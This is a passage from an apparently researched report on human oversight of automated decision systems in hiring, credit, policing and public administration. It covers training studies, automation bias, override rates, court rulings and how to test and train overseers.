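| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 psychology students | 30 students who took a health and safety course | No improvement on any of three tests |
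| Half a day in person | 204 Australian government staff who compare faces | 42 online workers who took a course on resolving conflicts | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 British police officers and civilian staff | 20 students who took two courses already known not to work | Small improvement on two tests, none on realistic casework |

The results of the one-hour courses were 33 to 111 times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. For the half-day course, they were 5 to 14 times more likely. The half-day trainees had done this work for seven years on average, so they might have had little left to learn. But the 99 who had never taken a course before did not improve either.

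After three days of training, police staff scored 93% on a standard test that uses sharp photographs taken on the same day. The training accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores that other factors left unexplained. On pairs like those in their own casework, with a police photograph next to a much poorer image, they scored 72%, and the students in the comparison group scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that blurred images may not contain enough detail for a feature-by-feature comparison, which would mean the method works least well on the pictures street cameras produce.

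The half-day and three-day tests compared trainees with online workers or students rather than with the trainees' colleagues, so the groups may have differed in ways other than training. The three-day test was also small, and a few people's data files were corrupted. Still, the results agree with the only earlier published evaluation of such a course, a 1970s study in which police officers did no better than an untrained group after three days of teaching.

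### A lesson on ears and moles

A later course that taught much less did improve people's accuracy. Forensic examiners had rated how similar 11 features were in pairs of faces, and their ratings of ears and of marks such as scars, moles and freckles were the best guide to whether two photographs showed the same person. Beginners undervalued both, so Towler and colleagues designed the course to teach them to compare those features. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* reports that the course raised beginners' accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage over them. The paper's own result is that the method also helps when masks cover part of the face.

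This is probably the best evidence that brief training can raise d′. The failed courses taught trainees to name six face shapes, which gave them more to say about every pair. This training taught them to look at the ears, which gives them a better basis for deciding whether two faces match.

Training may not reduce both kinds of face-matching error equally. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* describes an experiment in which people rated the features of two faces before deciding whether they matched. This made them more accurate when the photographs showed the same person, but not when they showed different people. An officer who improved in the same way would reject fewer true matches but confirm just as many false ones. The participants rated all 11 features, so the result may not hold for a course that concentrates on ears and marks. Before buying such a course, a police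 force should check whether it reduces both kinds of error and how often the force's own images show an ear.

Something similar should be possible in hiring and credit. A provider or employer could find out which signs most often accompany a wrong output and teach those. A recruiter might learn to look for a gap in the employment dates next to a low score, and an underwriter for a debt at an address where the applicant has never lived. Designing such a lesson requires first collecting many of the system's known errors, which is one reason general courses are much more common.

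### What long apprenticeship adds

Forensic face examiners identify faces better than almost anyone else, and their training looks quite different from a course. According to Towler and colleagues, they work under senior analysts who tell them whether their decisions were right and comment on how they analysed the features. They also seem to see faces differently. Their ratings of single features predict identity better than beginners' ratings do, and turning the photographs upside down impairs their performance less. The three-day course produced neither of these changes.

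The evidence does not quite show that mentoring is what makes examiners skilled. People with a talent for faces may be more likely to apply for the job and to be chosen for it, and they may care more about doing well in tests. However, Towler and colleagues point out that talent and motivation do not explain why examiners judge faces differently. Researchers would have to follow trainees for years to settle the question.

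An experiment by Dowsett and Burton supports mentoring. People who were bad at comparing faces made some decisions together with people who were good at it, and afterwards did better on their own. Pairing a weak reviewer with a strong one for a few weeks is inexpensive, and might help the weaker one more than another half-day course.

The passport officers showed that years in the job without feedback are no substitute for training. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that staff who do fast face comparisons typically receive between one hour and five days of training, most of it not based on research. It recommends practice with feedback, using varied photographs of the same person as well as photographs of different people. Identity card and passport photographs lead trainees to underestimate how much one person's face can vary.

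Even people with deep expertise can also be misled by a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
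|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Long experience reduced the harm to the best readers' accuracy by about a third, but they still misread more than half of these mammograms. Their years of practice reading mammograms had not taught them to spot this particular system's errors. The experiment did not involve hiring, credit or policing, and the task in those fields most similar to reading an image to a fixed scale is comparing faces. Still, the result should worry a bank that relies on its senior underwriters to notice when the scoring model fails.

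### Why short general courses so often fail

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the effectiveness of oversight depends partly on how detectable errors are and on the overseer's ability to identify them. A general course on neural networks does little to improve either. It teaches overseers that errors happen, but they need to know whether a particular output is wrong.

In a recent trial, doctors trained in AI did better when they also got help with individual cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a rating with a traffic light, calculated from the judgements of three other language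 models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They had no more training than the others, so trained people can evidently still benefit from a hint about where to look.

Lack of feedback is another reason. A trainee in a good course learns at once whether her answer was right, but on the job she hardly ever finds out. An underwriter who reads 40 files a day from a system that gets 1% of them wrong sees about two wrong scores a week, so she has little chance to practise her new skills and even less chance to correct them.

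Skills that people seldom use also tend to fade, and better systems give overseers fewer errors to practise on. How quickly this happens to overseers is an open question. Bahner and colleagues tested their students straight after the practice, Kupfer and colleagues within the same session, and Towler and colleagues no later than the day after the course, so these experiments don't show whether an improvement lasts for days or years. Fading can't explain why some courses failed, because they failed immediately.

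### Satisfied trainees

Just before the final tests, Towler and colleagues asked people whether the training had made them better at identifying faces. Of those who took the half-day course, 93% said it had, but none of the tests showed any improvement. Even in the comparison group, whose members had spent an hour learning how to resolve conflicts, 31% believed they had become better at comparing faces.

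An agency that judged the half-day course by its feedback forms would have kept it, even though the course might have done some harm. Towler and colleagues warn that an ineffective course can strengthen people's misplaced confidence, and a confident officer may see less need to call and check where the suspect was.

The warned participants in the hiring experiment also rated their own decisions more highly, although they had chosen no better. Their higher self-ratings were partly justified, because two of the four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings without checking, and they had in fact checked more. People can easily notice their own diligence but have difficulty judging their accuracy unless someone gives them the correct answers.

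People find it just as hard to judge whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. The AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did, but they did not seem able to tell good influence from bad. A questionnaire that asks overseers whether the system improves their decisions will have the same problem.

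*Face matching and metacognition* sets out the argument that training should improve this kind of self-knowledge too, because judging faces and judging one's own judgements may be the same skill. An older study found that people estimated their scores in a logic test more accurately after a lesson in logic, but the researchers never confirmed that the lesson had made anyone better at logic.

### Trials that are hard to find

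Most recent trials of people checking AI come from medicine, and they usually vary something other than the training. It is hard to find a trial that trained working recruiters, underwriters or police officers on the errors their own system makes, then measured how many of its wrong and correct outputs they overrode.

The most useful experiment would be a simple one in which a bank randomly assigns 200 underwriters to either three hours of general teaching about AI or three hours of practice on the bank's own past scoring errors. The bank would then test both groups on files with known answers, a week later and again after six months. Both courses should take the same number of hours, because otherwise the longer one might produce better results only because of the extra time. Similar trials could show whether practice on one kind of error helps people catch other kinds, and how often they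 need a refresher.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an AI tool since 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to look into. Researchers who interviewed and observed the staff found that they had had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it (*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, 2022). The researchers then asked the staff to help design training materials, starting with what the staff thought they needed to learn, but did not plan to fully develop the materials or introduce them for that tool.

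## What do overseers need besides training, and when should something else replace them?

A trained overseer also needs time to examine a case, authority to disagree with the system, information that the system didn't use and some way to find out whether she was right. Public bodies have often asked staff to oversee algorithms without giving them these things. An organisation that can't provide them gains little by having someone sign off every decision. It may protect people better by monitoring outcomes, commissioning audits, hearing appeals or not using the system at all.

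The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected many cases of failed oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out the mistaken assumptions behind them, including that overseers know what to do, can do it and have the authority to decide.

### Time for each case

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a recruiter needs four minutes to read a CV properly. Reading them all takes about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks. If her manager gives her one day of seven and a half hours, she has 27 seconds for each CV.

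The company would have needed about the same 67 hours without the ranking tool. Employers buy these tools to avoid that work, so properly checking every output would cancel most of the saving. This is probably why overseers' time is so often cut first. In comments about automated bans on Gmail accounts, University of Michigan professor Ben Green describes overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

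The time an overseer needs depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS gives the example of a photograph of someone driving. A person can confirm at a glance that it shows a driver, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law.

With only one day, the recruiter could read the top 20 CVs and a random 60 of the other 980, which would take five hours and 20 minutes. If 5% of the lower-ranked applicants deserve an interview, her sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is a little under half.

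At an error rate of 5%, the tool has wrongly placed 49 good applicants near the bottom, and she will find only about three of them in the sample. But if all three had career breaks, she can search the other 920 CVs for career breaks and read the ones that have them.

The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may get no help. An employer can avoid the first problem by holding back all rejections until the recruiter has read the sample. To reduce the second, the EDPS recommends sampling across different groups of people and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

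### Authority to disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. According to HIIG, the algorithm put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Advisers could change a profile they disagreed with, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, they did so in just under one in 100 cases. It attributes this mainly to a lack of time, but also to advisers' fear of repercussions from their supervisors.

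They had reason to be afraid. The EDPS found that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The labour ministry had also given the job centres conflicting aims. It wanted staff to have the final say, but also wanted decisions to be more uniform across the country, and every override made them less uniform.

Fear of blame changes how sure a person must be before she overrides the system. Suppose an adviser expects nine times as much trouble for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong result. To minimize trouble, she should override only when she is more than 90% sure that the system is wrong. Her sensitivity (d′) is unchanged, but her criterion is much stricter, so she will let through many errors that she suspects. If nobody traces accepted errors back to her, she has no selfish reason to override at all.

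Targets can have the same effect. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and often sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management set performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. These employees could have stopped a wrong notice, but a course on automation bias would not have addressed the main problem, which was the targets. Loyalty to an employer can have this effect even without targets. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the recruiters and bankers put company interests before fairness.

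An organisation can remove some of this pressure cheaply. If a manager has to sign overrides, she can also sign a random share of the decisions that follow the system's recommendation. If the organisation investigates bad loans that an underwriter approved against the score, it can also investigate cases where the underwriter refused a good applicant because of the score. It can judge both kinds of decision by what the underwriter knew at the time, since even a sensible override will sometimes turn out badly.

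### Information and feedback

An overseer who sees only the output and the data behind it can do little more than repeat the calculation. The Polish profiles were based partly on questions with fixed answers, including one about the main obstacle to returning to work that had 22 options. To judge whether a profile fitted someone, an adviser had to learn something the form didn't cover.

Explanations of the output don't fill this gap, and they can make decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Knowing why the system had chosen a drug didn't give them the reason they needed to doubt the choice.

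Overseers also need feedback on their decisions, which is scarce in hiring and credit. Appeals can provide some if the organisation sends the result to the person who made the decision. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling in Poland had deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. The people who knew best that a profile was wrong therefore had no formal way to tell the adviser.

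### Why a low override rate proves little

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. It scores each prisoner on 43 risk factors, and judges considering parole see its conclusions in the prisoner's report, according to Euronews (2024). Staff don't have to agree with the tool, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their own evaluation seems to match it in the great majority of cases. Elsewhere in Spain, police use VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

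These figures don't prove that staff approve whatever the computer shows them, because two good experts who read the same file will often agree without either copying the other. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient.

Two clerks with the same override rate can also perform very differently. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and each clerk reviews them all and overrides 100, a rate of 1%. One clerk overrides exactly the 100 wrong decisions. The other overrides 100 at random, which on average corrects one error and adds 99.

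The rate does set a ceiling on how many errors staff can have corrected:

largest possible H = override rate ÷ the system's error rate

Officers overrode VioGén in 5% of cases. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, those overrides could have corrected at most a quarter of its errors, but if it were wrong in 4%, they could have corrected all of them. The 95% acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret until someone measures how often the system is wrong.

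That is harder than it sounds for a tool that predicts risk. Eticas Foundation points to an official study of 410 prisoners on temporary release, in which 42.7% of those whom RisCanvi had rated as a high or medium risk for violence did not reoffend. Those ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because a prisoner with a 60% chance of reoffending can fairly be called "high risk" even if he never reoffends. An auditor would have to check whether people with the same rating reoffended about as often as the tool predicted, and whether staff who departed from its ratings made more accurate predictions.

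The Polish rate is more damning than the Spanish ones because there is other evidence about the advisers' working conditions. They were overloaded and had no clear guidelines on when to override, and some of their managers had told them not to.

### Uber's two reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human review was real. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and Uber argued that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information.

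On paper, this was a stronger check than many applicants for a job or a loan receive. The court still held that Uber had closed three of the accounts by solely automated means, which breached Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a human had plausibly intervened in a real way in that case.

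The court was not convinced that the manual investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and the driver's explanation had helped settle the matter. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court's decision on this point.

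*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that European guidance on the GDPR already said that human involvement must not be just symbolic and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Uber ruling shows what kind of evidence can establish this. Notes of an interview, or a record of cases in which a driver's explanation changed the result, would be much stronger evidence than a protocol, which proves only what staff should have done.

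The interview was also useful because the driver may have information that the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains a suspicious detour. But a company could interview every driver, keep perfect notes and still close the wrong accounts. The ruling concerned data protection law, not how well the reviewers judged cases.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. The Dutch authority found that Uber had blocked drivers without human intervention, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It says it has never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report on Euronext.

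### Screens that make people think first

Designers have tried to improve human review by changing what reviewers see and when. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. Participants had to make meals lower in carbohydrates with help from an AI. One design showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another showed it after the person had made a first choice, and a third made people wait for it.

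With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw only a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. That looks like a shift in the criterion, not a gain in sensitivity. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Recording the first answer did not make them slower.

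Judging first also leaves a record. If an underwriter writes "approve", sees a low score and changes her answer to "refuse", her bank knows that the score changed her mind. Over a year, the bank can see how often this happens and, for the loans it makes, whether the changes were right. For tasks that aren't urgent, the EDPS suggests collecting these prior decisions to detect automation bias.

Many lawyers favour requiring overseers to give written reasons for their decisions, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a computer simulation made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, however, telling people that they would have to explain their decisions had no clear effect. The effect of written reasons may depend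 largely on whether anyone reads them.

It also matters which decisions require a written reason. If an underwriter must justify overriding the score but not accepting it, she can get through her files fastest by agreeing with it. If she must justify every decision and each reason takes two minutes, 1,000 files will take about 33 more hours, and she will probably start pasting in stock phrases.

| Remedy | Effect in experiments | Main cost | Where it fits best |
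|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Less agreement with wrong output, and sometimes with correct output too | Someone has to read every case in full | Single credit files and short candidate lists |
| Written reasons | Mixed results from making people accountable | Minutes per case, and stock phrases | Refusals, and a random sample of acceptances |
| A delay, or output only on request | Less agreement with wrong output | Irritation, and habit may wear the effect away | A small number of doubtful cases |

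None of these remedies does much for the recruiter with 1,000 ranked CVs. She would have to read them all to judge them before seeing the ranking. She could rank the 60 in her sample herself before seeing the tool's order, then compare the two.

### The case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) thinks that better screens and working conditions leave a deeper problem unsolved. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they share the untested assumption that people can do so. To him, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

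His other objection follows from this one. If oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, a rule requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so adopt a tool it could not have defended otherwise. Vendors and agencies then avoid responsibility for the harm the tool causes, because the official could in theory have prevented it.

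The EDPS quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, an overseer who lacks real control takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system. In a case like Robodebt, people could easily ask why a clerk had approved a particular notice and overlook the managers who set the targets.

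IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, fits Green's argument well. According to the EDPS, the system recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in several cases. Its providers had relied on oncologists to catch such errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. Having a doctor involved had made it seem less urgent to check whether the recommendations were good enough.

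Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The proposal would have suited the Polish case. A trial in a few job centres could have shown that advisers almost never changed a profile, before the whole country relied on them to do so. The proposal is harder to apply to private employers and banks, which have no electorate to ask. The evidence would also go out of date, because a new version of the model makes different errors. A strict test could also block a flawed tool that is fairer than the officials who now decide alone, unless the agency has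 to measure the officials' errors too.

### What people can still contribute

The usual reply to Green is that people can do things an algorithm can't. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give three reasons for human oversight: it can correct errors and bias, it makes someone responsible for the decision, and it brings in empathy and context. They accept that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack time and knowledge, but argue that the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least to regulators.

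Context is the most convincing of these. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who finds out that a failing student is caring for siblings at home. A grading system that receives only marks cannot account for this, just as the bank's system could not represent the man's severance payment. But the teacher learns about the siblings because she talks to the student. A reviewer who works through files without any contact with the people in them has far less context to add.

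There is also evidence, which Green discusses, that staff can catch errors in real work. Because of a technical fault, Allegheny County's child welfare tool sometimes showed hotline staff the wrong risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff could also compare the score with information about the allegation itself. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule, although it accurately describes many working arrangements.

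The law can hold a bank responsible for its scoring system without making an underwriter sign each refusal, so the argument about responsibility is weaker than it looks. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so it can't compensate a victim, and fear of a penalty won't deter it. But a bank can compensate a victim, and penalties can deter it. A manager who can change or withdraw the system should answer for it within the bank.

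People can also stop a failing system, which requires much less of them than judging individual cases. A recruiter who can't tell whether the applicant in 140th place deserves an interview can still see that the tool has rejected every applicant from one university. She then needs the power to switch it off. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

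### Monitoring, audit, appeal and refusal

An organisation can't drop its overseers if the AI Act classifies its system as high-risk. But outside biometric identification, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each output, so overseers could spend most of their time on other kinds of checking. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions would still apply.

Outcome monitoring is usually the cheapest option. An employer can use it much as a bank does, for example by comparing how often its hiring tool rejects people with and without career breaks. But it works only if someone has the authority to change the system when the figures look bad.

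Independent audits examine what an organisation may prefer to ignore. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine the overseers as well as the software: how often they follow it, whether they see its output too early, whether they have enough time, and whether their managers welcome disagreement. The VioGén audit produced the 95% figure. Eticas also audited RisCanvi, which by 2022 had affected the cases of about 7,713 people. But auditors depend on data, and according to Eticas, the Catalan authorities had reportedly released only one study with detailed information on how RisCanvi related to reoffending.

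Auditors can also become too friendly with those they audit. The EDPS describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", in which organisations assume that overseers may be biased or mistaken and design their oversight to account for this. They would justify each system in writing, rotate auditors, spread decisions among several people and publish the results of tests on their oversight. Laux accepts that this would not remove all the risk. It may also fail if the whole organisation shares a bias, since a new auditor from the same culture could make the same mistakes.

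Appeals draw on what the affected person knows, but they can be very slow. Uber's 2026 fine resulted from a complaint that the French regulator received in 2020 from an association representing more than 170 drivers. A driver who can't work needs an answer within days. Because many people never appeal, a low number of appeals is no better evidence than a low number of overrides.

Sometimes organisations should not use a system at all. The EDPS argues that organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment because a reviewer can't fix a tool whose basic idea is unsound. The same applies if nobody can say what a correct output would be, or if the harm is irreversible and no one could catch an error in time. The Polish government scrapped its profiling system after advisers had nominally overseen it for years.

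### When the system is better than its overseer

Besides operators' loss of practice, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge saw a more basic problem with automation. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. She called this "an impossible task" in a passage that the EDPS quotes. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

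An overseer can be useful without matching the system at the task it does best. An underwriter who predicts defaults less accurately than the model can still check whether the facts it used are true, such as whether a debt on the record belongs to the applicant.

This suggests limiting overrides of very accurate systems to cases in which the overseer can point to a fact that was missing from the system's data or wrong in it. Suppose a bank's model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and 30 of them come from false data that a document could disprove. An underwriter who overrides only when she has such a document might correct 20 of those 30 and add five new errors, because some documents are misleading. The bank would end up with 85 wrong decisions, compared with 1,030 in the earlier example, where an underwriter overrode the same kind of system on her general judgement.

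The rule does nothing about the other 70 errors, and it would stop an experienced underwriter from acting on a well-founded suspicion that she can't document. She could still refer such a case to a colleague or phone the applicant to look for proof.

There are also questions that a more accurate model could not answer. A model can estimate how likely a part-time worker is to repay, but the bank's managers have to decide whether it is fair to refuse people credit because they work part-time. It is better to decide this once, in the rules for the system, than to leave each underwriter to decide it differently.

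Accuracy can also change suddenly. A model that was right 99% of the time last month may fail after a software update causes it to read monthly salaries as annual ones. An underwriter can notice that refusals have doubled within days even if she can't predict defaults better than the model, but she needs the daily figures and the authority to halt the system while she finds out why.

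## How can an organisation train overseers and test whether they can do the job?

An organisation can test whether its overseers catch errors by giving them cases in which it already knows the system is wrong and counting how often they override it. Cases like these, with feedback, are probably also its best training material. The AI Act prescribes no syllabus, so the programme proposed here is based on evidence about training and working conditions, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

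Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 of the AI Act calls for. Company courses mostly teach people to use AI productively, whereas the law is concerned with how systems fail. For people who oversee high-risk systems, Velasco and colleagues recommend a documented assessment of competence instead of a record of attendance, but they point out that there is not yet a validated way to measure what people have learned.

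### A programme in five steps

An organisation starts by listing the system's known errors. A bank, for example, can collect them from the provider's instructions, from complaints, from overrides that turned out to be right and from an audit of randomly chosen files. The audit matters most because it can reveal errors nobody has noticed.

Following a CV through the software helps train overseers of a hiring tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages: the software extracts facts from the CV, turns them into numbers, scores the applicant against the job and draws up a shortlist, and then a person decides. If an unusual layout makes the software miss a qualification, a recruiter can see the mistake by comparing the CV with the extracted facts, but a scoring mistake is much harder to see. Punzi and colleagues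 also warn that a firm that builds its tool on another company's language model may not get the technical information it needs. Its customers would then receive an incomplete list of errors and have to find more of them themselves.

Next, managers decide what an overseer should do about each kind of error, such as whether an underwriter needs documentary proof to override a score. They also decide which errors justify stopping the system and who can stop it.

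In practice sessions, the overseer gives her own answer, sees the system's output, makes a final decision and learns at once whether she was right. The cases should cover every kind of error on the list, because practice on one kind may not help with another. They should also include correct outputs that look wrong, such as a good score for a borrower with an unusual job. Otherwise she may learn to override anything strange. Real past cases are best, but the organisation can construct cases for errors that are dangerous and rare.

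Before assigning anyone to oversight, the organisation tests them on cases they haven't seen. Someone who misses one kind of error can practise on that kind and take a new test, but anyone who still overturns too many correct outputs should do a different job.

The last step is to retest overseers. A model update can immediately make their knowledge out of date, because the new version makes different mistakes. Skills may also fade during a long absence. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that airport screeners need repeated computer-based training to keep their detection rates high. Nobody knows how often AI overseers should be retested. Velasco and colleagues suggest a review at least once a year and whenever the system changes. A large bank could work out its own interval by retesting some underwriters after three months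 and others after six, then comparing how far their scores had dropped.

The content differs a good deal between the three jobs.

| | Recruiter | Underwriter | Face examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors to practise on | Lost qualifications, penalties for career breaks, good applicants ranked low | Another person's debt, missing income, out-of-date records | Close look-alikes, poor images, lists without the right person |
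| When to override | The CV contradicts the extracted facts, or the tool used a reason the employer has ruled out | A document disproves a fact behind the score | The faces don't support the match, whatever the similarity score |
| How the organisation knows the right answer | From the CV for factual errors, but rarely for merit | From documents, and from repayment if the bank made the loan | From photographs of people whose identity it knows |
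| What the test can easily miss | Bias between equally good applicants | Wrong refusals that never reach her | Mistakes that she makes only when real matches are rare |

The face examiner's test can have the clearest right answers of the three, since two photographs either show the same person or don't. The recruiter's test has the least clear ones. An employer can prove that its tool overlooked a nursing diploma, but not that the applicant ranked 140th would have been a better nurse than the one ranked third. It should therefore use only provable errors to measure what share the recruiter catches, and test for bias separately.

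### Procedure and performance

To test whether an underwriter disagrees with the score in the right cases, an organisation needs to measure her hit rate (H) and false override rate (F). An attendance record shows only that she was present, and a count of her overrides shows only how often she disagreed.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded which errors they caught. Checklists are cheap, but an arrangement can pass one without working. Experiments provide evidence of whether oversight works, but they need expertise that many small firms lack, and results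 from one workplace may not apply in another. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive.

So far, checklists for human oversight seem to be more developed than tests of how well people do it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. Each check is either a control, which examines procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that the system keeps secure logs. The checks for technical robustness, by contrast, include stress tests and simulated attacks. A bank could therefore pass all seven oversight checks even if its underwriters never noticed a wrong score.

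### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a bank thinks that an underwriter catches about 60% of wrong scores and wants to know the figure to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of wrong scores she must see is:

n = 1.96² × H(1 − H) ÷ (margin of error)²

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 93

If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the bank would need about 1,860 ordinary files to find 93 errors, and an auditor would have to check every file. At 15 minutes a file, that is 465 hours of work to assess one person. At an error rate of 1%, the bank would need 9,300 files.

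Seeded errors avoid most of this work because the bank already knows where they are. If the underwriter reads 40 files a day and the bank adds one seeded error a day, she will have seen 93 of them after about four and a half months. Adding three a day cuts that to six weeks, but about five of her 43 daily files would then be wrong instead of the usual two in 40. People catch more errors when errors are common, so the faster test would probably overstate how many she catches in her normal work.

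The false override rate takes less checking to measure from ordinary work. Suppose an overseer reads 2,000 files and overrides 100 scores. An auditor checks only those 100 and finds that 60 were wrong and 40 were correct. At an error rate of 5%, about 1,900 of the 2,000 scores were correct, so her false override rate is 40 out of 1,900, or about 2.1%.

The bank could try to estimate H from the same audit. If 100 of the 2,000 scores were wrong and she corrected 60, her H is 60%. But this estimate depends heavily on the system's error rate, a problem that seeding doesn't have. If the system was really wrong in 4% of cases, her H would be 75%, and at 6% it would be 50%.

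The bank also needs to estimate F more precisely than H. At an error rate of 5%, an underwriter with an H of 60% reduces errors only if her F is below about 3.2%. A classroom test with 93 correct scores could not distinguish an F of 3% from one of 6%. The bank needs about 1,120 correct scores to measure an F of around 3% to within one percentage point, and an underwriter would see that many in roughly six weeks. A new underwriter could spend those weeks making provisional decisions that a colleague confirms, so that the bank learns her F before she works alone.

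A company with two recruiters can't do all this. If it tests one of them on 20 known errors and she catches 12, her true hit rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. A test this small can identify someone who catches almost nothing, but it can't rank two competent people. The tool's provider could help by preparing the cases and pooling results from many customers, which would at least show which errors recruiters usually miss.

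### Fictional bombs in real luggage

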